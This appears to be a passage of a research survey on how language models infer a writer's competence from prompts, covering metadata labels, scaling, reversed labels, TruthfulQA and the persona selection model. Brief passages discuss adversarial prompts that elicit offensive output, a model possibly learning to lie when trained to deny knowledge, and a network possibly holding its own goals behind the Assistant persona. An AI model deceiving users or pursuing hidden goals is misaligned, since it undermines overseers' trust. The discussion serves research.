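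A wrong answer doesn't help the reader, and people who know least about a topic are also least likely to notice the mistake. Someone who mentions leaving school early isn't asking for wrong answers, so if the model could have answered correctly, its mistake looks like misalignment, as Chen and colleagues use the term, rather than incompetence.

Refusals and tone are harder to judge. An assistant may have good reason to be cautious about a dangerous request, but a user's interest in fishing is no reason to withhold the date of ovulation. Claude also gave a less educated user the correct answer, a bar graph, but wrote it in imitation broken English. That reply would pass a test of accuracy alone, although many users would find it insulting.

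### Education levels in the Economic Index

At first glance, Claude's replies in ordinary use seem to match the sophistication of users' prompts very closely. Anthropic (2026) examined a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025 for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the model. Claude estimated the years of schooling a person would need to understand the user's prompts and to understand the replies. The two estimates correlated at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. Anthropic concludes that Claude tends to give sophisticated replies only when users write sophisticated prompts.

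These correlations compare averages for places, not individual prompts and replies. They could be high even if Claude never adjusted to anyone's wording, because some subjects need difficult language in both the prompt and the reply. Prompts and replies about software development both required about 13.8 years of schooling, while those about managing everyday life required 9.1 to 9.4. Suppose the figures were 14 and 9 years, and people asked about nothing else. Prompts and replies would both average 13 years in a country where 80% of conversations were about software, and 10 years in a country where 20% were.

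Relationships between such averages can also reverse depending on which places are compared. In the same data, task success was lower in countries with more sophisticated prompts but higher in US states with more sophisticated prompts. The difference between states was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for other features of use. Claude also produced both sets of schooling estimates, so any tendency to rate technical vocabulary as advanced would raise both.

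The years of schooling needed to understand a text measure how hard it is to read, not whether it is correct. On Claude.ai, Anthropic estimated a success rate of 70% for tasks that needed less than a high school education and 66% for college-level tasks. The rate was slightly lower for the more sophisticated prompts, probably because they asked for harder work.

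## Training documents labelled by source or quality

A model has to infer what kind of text should follow from indirect clues such as spelling, education and job titles. Developers can remove some of this guesswork by putting a short label, such as a web address or a quality score, in front of each training document and training the model to predict the text after it. Whoever uses the model then chooses the label. The Codex researchers proposed labelling code by quality in this way.

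*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and the discussion site Reddit, using the author formula with "source" in place of "author". Without labels, the model has to estimate the source from the text, so a few sentences that sound like Reddit can push it towards writing like Reddit. A label that gives the source makes this estimate unnecessary.

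In the example of careful and careless programmers, three buggy functions raise the chance of another bug from 22.5% to 39.9%. If every training file had carried a correct label, a model given the label "careful" would keep the chance at 5% however many bugs the prompt contained. But the text can outweigh a label that is sometimes wrong. If one in a hundred files labelled "careful" came from a careless programmer, three bugs would make it 84% likely that the programmer was careless and raise the chance of another bug to 34%.

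### Control codes and quality tags

CTRL, a Salesforce model with 1.63 billion parameters, was an early example of this kind. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained it on 140 gigabytes of text, with a control code before each passage to indicate its origin. Given the words "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider when the code was for horror stories, and praised a good tool when the code was for product reviews. Some training passages began with their web address, and users could steer the model with new addresses. Reviews could also carry a star rating, which reflects the writer's opinion of the product, not the writer's skill.

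CTRL can also indicate where a passage came from. If the passage is much more probable under one code than under the others, it probably came from the source that code labels. A model trained without labels would have to make a similar inference internally.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled text by quality. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line in the training data, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. When they later generated text, they gave the model the "good" tag. They trained separate models, each with 124 million parameters, to avoid offensive language, to avoid personal information, and to follow PEP 8, a style guide for Python code. Tagging lowered the average toxicity score to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary training. Deleting bad text from the training data also worked well,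 but it reduced the models' general ability more than tagging did on two of the three tasks.

The tags also made the models less sensitive to bad prompts. Another model searched for ten rounds for prompts that would produce offensive language or personal information. The tagged models' scores for such output stayed up to ten times lower than those of ordinary models, but they kept rising from round to round, so the prompts still had some influence.

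The results for code are less encouraging, as the tagged model solved fewer HumanEval problems than an ordinary one. PEP 8 covers style, not whether a program works, but if the "good" tag had led the model to imitate a generally better programmer, it should have solved more. However, a tag on a single line may reveal little about the programmer, and a model this small can solve few of the problems with or without tags.

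### Real and invented web addresses

Most training text comes from the web, so its address can serve as a ready-made label. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. This step was necessary because a model trained only on labelled documents did worse than an ordinary model when it received no address, averaging 50.3% on ten tests compared with 55.7%.

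With the last step included, a 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so adding the addresses cut the data needed by a third.

Gao and colleagues then put web addresses in the prompt, some of them invented, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions. Adding an invented address suited to each test raised the labelled model's average accuracy from 56.7% to 57.2%, and the ordinary model's only from 55.7% to 55.8%. The effects were larger without demonstrations in the prompt. The table shows the labelled model's accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with two real addresses, one for a trivia site and one for a message board known for offensive content.

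| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

On the last two tests, the trivia site helped much more than the message board hurt. Personas showed the opposite pattern, since novice personas hurt and expert personas seldom helped. One likely reason is that these are base models. Without demonstrations, a base model has little evidence that a quiz question and a short correct answer should come next, and the name of a trivia site provides that evidence. Much of the gain may therefore come from specifying the task, as with the prompts for translating French.

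The same doubt applies to toxicity. Starting the prompt with en.wikipedia.org made toxic text several times less likely than it was for an ordinary model given no address, but encyclopedia articles rarely contain insults, whether or not their writers are competent.

### Which documents are worth remembering

A website label can speed up training even if it is meaningless. When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", the average score was still 56.7%, so documents from the same site only needed to share a label. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked almost as well, at 56.6%. The researchers suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups of documents, or may simply organise what it learns better, without regard to quality.

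Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, provide evidence for the first possibility. They trained models on invented biographies stating where people were born, studied and worked. One-eighth of the training text was useful, with each fact about a person appearing 100 times in varied wording. The rest was junk biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. Adding the junk could cut the useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token before every useful biography, the loss shrank to a factor of 2. With 300 appearances per fact, the token removed the loss.

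The model learned from the data alone that facts after the token were worth storing, and Allen-Zhu and Li expect names such as wikipedia.org to work in the same way. The junk was no less accurate or well written than the useful text, but its facts didn't recur, so the model had learned which source was worth memorising rather than which was accurate.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) found that tagging text by the reliability of its source helped models prioritise more reliable information in later training.

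### Topic, genre and quality

A web address indicates a document's topic and type as well as its likely quality. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared these kinds of information by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages labelled with a full address, a score for educational quality, or a topic and format. Models trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens performed as well as models trained without them on 100 billion, but only when the test prompts contained five demonstrations. The other labels did not speed up training, and the researchers could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported for their own training method.

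Labels in the prompt still had some effect. Adding a suitable topic and format to the prompt raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.5%, while adding the highest quality score raised it from 46.6% to 47.0%. Naming the topic and format therefore helped at least as much as claiming high quality.

Fan and colleagues also amplified the difference a label made to the model's predictions. When the label was the address of a medical news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" with "150 years of medical excellence" and credited the city with discovering insulin and X-rays, although insulin was discovered in Canada and X-rays in Germany. The address of a respectable source had changed the subject to medicine but had not made the text reliable.

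In a follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) partly revise the result for quality scores. They point out that the earlier scores had only three values, because the dataset already excluded low-scoring pages. Two-digit scores saved as much data as addresses did. They also trained models with only part of the address. The website's name, which usually reflects format and quality, gave an average of 47.2%, and the rest of the address, which usually reflects the topic, gave 46.9%. The full address gave 47.7%, and ordinary training gave 46.7%. Quality alone therefore can't explain why addresses help.

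The follow-up also tested what models infer when there is no informative label. The researchers put the same five meaningless tokens before a model's training documents. The trained model's attention to these tokens differed between documents of high, medium and low quality, but not clearly between topics or formats. In another test, models trained with addresses received text without them. Probes identified the quality of a document, and which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written it, more accurately from these models than from an ordinary one.

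This is evidence that models represent quality and authorship, and that labels can strengthen those representations. It doesn't show that models connect the two by estimating how competent a writer is. The quality score measured how educational a page was, so an expertly written film review might score poorly. The journalists could also differ in style without differing in skill.

Addresses carry other information too. *MAPLE* (2026) combines them with country and continent labels on news articles to help models answer questions that depend on the user's location. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes labels for content type, language, domain and source, none of which directly measures quality.

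A better test of author inference would use documents on the same subject and in the same genre, each labelled with its writer's measured skill. The chess models that receive a player's rating come closest to this test, since every game is the same kind of document. Those models play better or worse to match the rating.

### When labels weaken inference from the text

When a label gives a document's source, a model has less to infer from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied the effects of such labels with artificial languages. Each sequence came from a grammar with five levels of rules. At every level, the researchers chose one of two rule sets at random, which gives 32 possible grammars. Half the training sequences began with a label that revealed the choices at one, three or all five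 levels, and the other half began with blanks.

The researchers then gave the models the opening tokens of new sequences, with no labels, and checked whether the completed sequences followed the rules.

| Levels revealed in training | After 5 tokens | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
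| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Detailed labels were disastrous for very short prompts, but some labels helped with longer ones. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by dividing the prediction in two:

P(continuation | context) = Σ P(continuation | context, label) × P(label | context)

To continue an unlabelled sequence, a model has to infer the label from the text and continue accordingly. Labelled training examples already supply the label, so the model practises only continuing, and gets better at that but worse at inferring. Five tokens contain little evidence about the grammar, so poor inference ruins the result. After 25 tokens the grammar is easier to identify, and the extra practice in continuing can improve the result.

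Probing results support this explanation. After five tokens, probes identified the grammar at about chance level in models trained with three or five levels of labels, but more accurately in the model trained without labels. The difference had largely disappeared after 50 tokens.

The average next-token loss was almost the same in all the models, even around the fifth token. Higuchi and colleagues argue that worse inference and better continuation balance out, but it is odd that they would do so where the completions were so much worse. Small errors may have added up, since a single broken rule makes a whole sequence wrong.

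The trade-off also fits the results with real text. Addresses helped the models of Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi only when the prompt was long, and the model that Gao and colleagues trained entirely on labelled documents did badly when the prompt had no label. Together these results support the assumption behind author inference that models learn to infer hidden properties of a document because ordinary training text doesn't state them. The artificial grammars had no authors, but the same reasoning should apply to a writer's competence.

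### Keeping labels separate from the text

A label at the start of a prompt is part of the context, and later text can contradict it. Castillo and colleagues therefore built a model, Mancelle-3B, with a separate input for labels. The part of the model that generates text can read this input but cannot change it. The labels cover 844 kinds of content and style that may appear in the next stretch of text. During training, the researchers also joined pieces of different documents, which made the earlier text a poorer guide to what came next and the labels more useful.

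Mancelle-3B followed its labels about as closely as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a post-trained model of similar size, followed other forms of steering. It was also much more resistant to adversarial prompts. But when the user doesn't set the labels, the model predicts them from the text so far, so a poor prompt can still influence its inference about what kind of document it is continuing.

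## Whether larger models follow poor prompts more closely

When no label identifies a document's writer, a model has to infer the writer from the text. Larger models predict text better, so if the author-inference explanation is right, they should also recognise a bad writer sooner and imitate that writer more closely.

In the example of careful and careless programmers, a model too small to detect bugs predicts a 22.5% chance of a bug in the next function, whatever the context contains. A model that detects every bug predicts a 39.9% chance after three buggy functions and a 12.0% chance after three clean ones. Better prediction has therefore created a gap of 28 percentage points. But a larger model can usually write better code too, which may hide the effect.

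### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy after a poor prompt, the gap in accuracy between good and poor prompts, or how often the model copies a specific error. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether larger models follow poor prompts more closely.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved after good prompts | 30% | 70% |
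| Problems solved after poor prompts | 20% | 50% |
| Gap | 10 points | 20 points |
| Share of successes lost | 33% | 29% |
| Answers that copy the prompt's own error | 10% | 2% |

Whether a poor prompt harms the large model more than the small one depends on the measure. The gap in success rate between good and poor prompts is twice as wide for the large model, and the poor prompt divides its odds of success by 2.3, compared with 1.7 for the small model. But the large model loses a smaller share of its successes, copies the error less often, and performs better than the small model after either kind of prompt.

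Codex followed a similar pattern. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that larger Codex models wrote better code after buggy examples than smaller ones did, even though the gap between results after good examples and after buggy ones grew. They attribute the growing gap to imitation of buggy training data. Some growth would be likely anyway, because a model that solves 3% of problems after good examples can't lose more than 3 percentage points.

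### Larger models and reversed labels

The best-known result on model size is from *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023), which tested five model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT and Google's PaLM, on two-class tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt contained 16 labeled examples per class. The researchers swapped a growing share of these labels, from none to all, and scored the models' answers against the true labels. A model that scored 80% with correct labels would score 20% if all the labels were swapped and it fully followed them.

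Small models' accuracy fell only slightly and often stayed at or above chance even when every label was wrong. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The researchers conclude that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges as models get larger.

The researchers' definition of "small" makes this conclusion partly circular. They class the largest GPT-3 model as small, although it has about 175 billion parameters, because it never fell clearly below chance. It also did no better than guessing on two of the tasks when the labels were correct, and a model can't reverse its answers on a task it can't do. PaLM, with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, provides the clearest comparison because OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models.

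A second test replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". This reduced the accuracy of large models only a little, and that of small models much more. On film reviews, the mid-sized text-curie-001 scored 74 points higher with meaningless labels than with swapped ones. It could learn a new rule from demonstrations but seldom adopted one that contradicted the ordinary meaning of the words.

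The models that followed swapped labels were therefore also good at learning new labels in general. Their scores may have fallen because they got better at learning a rule, not because they imitated a careless labeller more closely.

Size also matters less in newer models. In Krishna Kumar's experiments, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.4% on film reviews after eight swapped demonstrations. That is well below chance, although the model is less than a twentieth the size of the largest GPT-3. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned reversed labels on some tasks. The next table averages Krishna Kumar's results for three post-trained Gemma 3 models over all eight tasks.

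| Gemma 3 model | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.9% | 51.5% | 15.4 points |
| 4 billion | 79.5% | 67.4% | 12.1 points |
| 12 billion | 84.4% | 59.6% | 24.8 points |

The 12-billion-parameter model has the largest gap, but the middle-sized model has the smallest, so the gap does not change steadily with size among these three models. Three models are also too few to establish a trend.

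Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, explain the greater sensitivity of large models without any reference to authors. They studied a one-layer network that learns from demonstrations to predict a number from several input features. A network of size *r* can use only *r* independent combinations of those features. The researchers prove that the best such network keeps the *r* combinations that vary most and gives combination *i* the weight

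*v*ᵢ = *N* / ((*N* + 1)λᵢ + Σλ)

Here *N* is the number of demonstrations in each training prompt, λᵢ is the variance of combination *i*, and Σλ is the total variance. All other combinations get a weight of zero. A larger network uses more of the minor combinations and picks up more of the noise that wrong labels add to them. Tests on Llama models agreed with this analysis. A large model could therefore be more sensitive to bad demonstrations just because it extracts more from every demonstration. This effect could also have widened the gap for Codex.

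### What symbol tuning restored

Instruction tuning, a form of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM less likely to follow swapped labels. With every label swapped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but no instruction-tuned version (Flan-PaLM) fell below chance. Flan-PaLM was also better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* concludes that instruction tuning strengthens both learning from demonstrations and reliance on the usual meanings of words, but strengthens the reliance on usual meanings more. This conclusion rests on one pair of model families, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also given further training, followed swapped labels more closely than PaLM did.

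In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) partly reversed the change by training Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters as labels. The prompts had no instructions or meaningful labels, so the model could work out each task only from its demonstrations. Although this training included no reversed labels, agreement with reversed labels rose by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the 540-billion one.

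The tuned models followed reversed labels about as well as the original PaLM models or better, but on average they were still close to chance. They also improved at working out simple operations on lists of numbers, a task the extra training did not cover. Symbol tuning seems to have restored a general tendency to learn from demonstrations rather than to imitate incompetent people. On ordinary prompts with both instructions and meaningful labels, tuning lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 63.9% to 57.6% but slightly improved the larger models' accuracy.

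### Misconceptions and inverse scaling

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) popularized the idea that larger models might imitate human errors more closely. It tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on 817 questions, each preceded by a set of ordinary trivia questions and answers.

| GPT-3 model | True answers | Informative answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
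| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Truthfulness fell as model size increased, but an answer counted as true as long as it made no false claim. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model's answer was only "You smash a mirror," while the largest model's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative was slightly higher for the largest model than for the smallest.

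Lin and colleagues had also discarded draft questions that the largest model consistently answered correctly, which made the test especially hard for that model. But the trend was similar in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which they had not used to choose the questions. When they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Both results support the view that larger models had learned more human misconceptions.

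The size comparison shows which errors models reproduce by default, not how closely they follow a bad writer, because the trivia in these prompts was not poorly written. The researchers varied the prompt only for the largest model. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised its share of true answers to 58.1%, and one that discouraged it lowered the share to 12.5%. The share of answers that were both true and informative changed less, to 21.4% and 10.9% respectively, because the encouraging prompt mostly produced more non-committal replies.

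Later models reversed the trend, with the largest versions of InstructGPT, DeepMind's Gopher and an Anthropic assistant model doing better than smaller ones on a multiple-choice version of the test. Anthropic's model still got worse as it grew when it had no assistant training. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus later scored about 80% in experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues.

McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which models do worse as their training compute grows. It drew 99 entries, 11 of which won a prize. The organisers attributed the decline to imitation of human errors in only one winning task, which tested whether a logical conclusion follows from two statements. The correct answer was always "Yes", so a small model that tended to answer "Yes" could score 100%. GPT-4 later scored almost perfectly on the same task.

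Another winning task, more directly relevant to poor prompts, required models to repeat a sentence exactly, including an error such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the typo. Larger models did worse at the task because they more often corrected it.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance rose again in sufficiently large PaLM models on six of the eleven prize-winning tasks. With one demonstration in the prompt, scores on every task that had shown inverse scaling either recovered at large sizes or stayed flat.

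More recent work on inverse scaling has moved away from imitation. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) studies tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger open models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in ordinary benchmarks, even though the prompts contained no poor writing.

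### Whether larger models update faster

A larger model might also need fewer mistakes to recognise a bad writer. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, measure the speed of updating by adding a number, *K*, to Bayes' rule. For two possible writers and *n* similar examples, their rule amounts to

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^(*K* × *n*)

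With *K* = 1, the model updates exactly as in the example of the two programmers, where each bug multiplies the odds of carelessness by 8. With *K* = 0.5, two bugs have the same effect as one bug with *K* = 1. After one bug, the predicted chance of another would be 36.1% for the faster model and 30.9% for the slower one. After three bugs, it would be 39.9% and 38.5%. The speed of updating therefore matters most in short prompts, and faster updating alone could not explain a large gap between models after many demonstrations.

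Arora and colleagues estimated *K* for small transformers trained on synthetic text of the kind Xie and colleagues used. Networks with one or two layers did not learn from the examples in the prompt. The others, which had 22 to 114 million parameters, updated faster when the examples were longer, and this effect was stronger in the larger networks. With further training on text from just one of the five hidden concepts, the larger networks' starting odds shifted towards that concept more slowly. If real models behave the same way, a large model would need more post-training to treat a careless writer as improbable.

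The evidence from real models is weaker. For seven post-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula predicted behaviour about as well as three curves with no Bayesian basis. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. Samanta and colleagues found that larger models often became too certain, which is consistent with faster updating but not with more accurate updating.

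### How the answer depends on the measure

The table compares smaller or weaker models with larger or stronger ones in the experiments that allow it.

| Poor material in the prompt | Accuracy after it | Gap between good and poor |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy examples, Codex | Rose | Grew |
| Buggy beginning of a function, CodeGen | Rose from 0.7% to 3.1% | Grew from 42.3 to 51.8 points |
| Reversed labels, models from 2020–2022 | Fell | Grew |
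| Reversed labels, Gemma 3 | Rose, then fell | Shrank, then grew |
| Incorrect draft solution, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5 | Rose from 18.8% to 81.7% | Shrank from 33.1 to 5.8 points |
| Badly structured programs, open models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not comparable | Shrank from 8.6–15.1 points to no significant difference |

The experiments on late layers, the running sum and typing errors found effects at several model sizes, without a clear trend.

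Larger models are usually more accurate than smaller ones after poor material in the prompt. The main exception is reversed labels, where a lower score can mean that the model has learned the reversal from the prompt. Larger models copied typos less often but adopted consistent reversals more readily, so the effect of size on copying depends on whether the error looks accidental or systematic.

Most of the evidence that the gap grows with model size comes from base models and early post-trained models that developers have since replaced. The gap shrank in two comparisons of recent post-trained models, but those models also differ in training and developer, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. The Codex results most directly support the prediction that larger models follow a bad writer more closely, because the examples contained varied mistakes unrelated to the next problem.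 However, those results cover only one family of base models, tested in 2021.

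## What assistant training changes

Output has followed the quality of the prompt most clearly in base models and in models with little post-training. A base model has only the context to tell it who is writing. Post-training might end the guessing by giving the model one writer to continue, a knowledgeable assistant. In the author formula, nearly all the probability would then go to a single author, whatever the context contained:

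P(continuation | context) ≈ P(continuation | assistant, context)

If post-training has firmly fixed how competently the model writes, a careless prompt would no longer lead it to write carelessly, though its answers would still depend on the question. The drawback is that the model would likely be bad at writing as someone less able.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues call their detailed version of this idea the persona selection model. They propose that a model learns in pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the trained model behaves.

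On this view, post-training mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has. Training a base model to write good code, for example, mainly changes which kind of programmer it imitates. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on this. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data, but in another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities.

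The best evidence Marks and colleagues offer is that most of the internal features researchers can identify in a base model still represent the same things after post-training. A feature for sarcasm, for example, is active when people in ordinary documents are sarcastic, and amplifying it makes the Assistant sarcastic. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

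The Assistant also seems to depend on the chat format. Given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without that format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as part of a programming notebook and continued with the notebook's settings. A post-trained model that completes a bare code file may therefore still be inferring who wrote it.

Under the persona selection model, a mistake can come from a trait of the Assistant or from the limits of the underlying network. Similarly, if a character in a story claims that water boils at 50°C, the story's author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. Marks and colleagues attribute errors such as "9.11 > 9.9" to the network's limits. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to test with wrong answers, since either source could produce them.

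### Behaviour without anyone to imitate

The main rival view is that reinforcement learning builds goal-directed behaviour that doesn't imitate anyone. It clearly can do so in games, where networks that began with random parameters and never saw a human game learned to play chess and Go better than any person. Marks and colleagues accept that the same could happen in language models and are unsure how complete their own account is.

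The network behind an AI assistant might have goals of its own and play the Assistant as an actor plays a part. At the other extreme, it might be like a simulator with no goals, where only the simulated Assistant has any. In between, it might learn a simple mechanism that switches between personas to satisfy its training objective.

One of their examples shows how such switching could affect competence. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, but the model would have become less knowledgeable because training rewarded the switch, not because the prompt suggested an ignorant writer.

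A coin-flip experiment shows that post-trained models are not pure predictors of text. The prompt was an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a probability problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the prompt, its base model typically split about evenly between the two results. The Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposedly written by the user. Marks and colleagues think a simulator could still behave this way if the Assistant's traits carried over to other characters.

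They also argue that personas are likely to survive post-training, because developers mostly reward replies that a helpful, knowledgeable person could have written, and adapting an existing character to write them is easier than building something new. This may change as reinforcement learning grows or moves to tasks unlike anything people do. In their experience, the theory described assistants' behavior no less well after the large increase in post-training during 2025.

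### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They then averaged the activations for every role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, bards and ghosts were towards the other, and the model's default character was almost at the professional end. The axis itself is a simple difference, much like Karvonen's skill vector for chess:

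Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations in other roles

When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its real name. After researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant persona, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Some of this structure exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant, the models more often completed "My job is to" as a therapist, consultant or other helpful professional would. This supports the claim that post-training builds the Assistant from human characters already in the base model.

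To measure drift, the researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models being tested stayed within the Assistant's normal range when they helped with coding and writing, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message's content explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. The drift looks more like a reaction to the current request than a slowly changing estimate of who is writing, although each user message also depended on the conversation before it.

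Lu and colleagues then held Qwen and Llama near the Assistant with a method they call activation capping. If *a* is the position on the axis, *v* is the axis direction and τ is the lowest position allowed, then

new activations = old activations + max(τ − *a*, 0) × *v*

Capping has no effect while the model is above the limit. With the best settings, it cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a harmful persona, without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, maths, emotional intelligence and following instructions.

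The axis seems to measure how closely a model is acting as the Assistant, which isn't the same as how competent it is. In Qwen and Llama, "amateur" stood out along a different direction, which ran from collective beings such as swarms to individual people. Lu and colleagues didn't vary code quality in their coding conversations, so it is unclear whether buggy code moves a model along the axis or whether capping would protect it from a poor prompt.

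A model may still draw on the Assistant while it plays someone else. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence news summaries as 22 personas and then judge, as each persona, whether it had written them. When the model played a distinctive character, such as a pirate, it tended to claim a summary if it was less uncertain about the words as that character than as the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive personas, the Assistant was among the three best of 23 possible points of comparison. These are only correlations in one model, but they suggest that a role can be a variation on the Assistant rather than a separate writer.

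### Simulated pupils who know too much

If the Assistant's abilities persist in other roles, simulated novices should perform too well. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai found an early sign of this in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), where they had models simulate people with different names estimating quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. With several newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer, 660°C. Earlier GPT models didn't show this "hyper-accuracy distortion", so the researchers suspected that training for truthfulness had caused it. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old imagining a trip to the moon. In the story, the child divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and got 3,982 hours, which is correct to the nearest hour.

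*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on reading comprehension. Pupils in the main comparison group answered 68.7% of questions correctly. Six models scored between 95.6% and 98.5% when told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, even though the prompt mentioned that the pupil might make mistakes. Stronger models were generally more accurate.

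The word "typical" may account for part of the gap. When most pupils get a question right, the typical answer is the right one, so a model that always gave the most common answer would score far above the average pupil. The sampling temperature of 0.7 explains much less. On a question with two options, it would raise a 68.7% chance of the right answer to about 75%. Balog and Bakken came closer to the pupils' results by having the model extract a few statements from the text and answer from those alone than by asking it to pretend to be a pupil.

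*From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) reports a similar failure on SAT algebra, where scores stayed within 14 points of the ceiling for every student profile across seven methods and three models. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a "competence paradox," in which a model can't unlearn expert methods when it plays someone who never learned them.

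But competence isn't completely fixed. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), open models played pupils at four levels of skill, and their results differed between levels in the expected way. The simulations also predicted how difficult maths questions were for real pupils, with correlations of up to 0.82. They were much worse at predicting which mistakes those pupils made. The most common wrong answer was the same for simulated and real pupils on only 31–47% of questions, modestly above chance.

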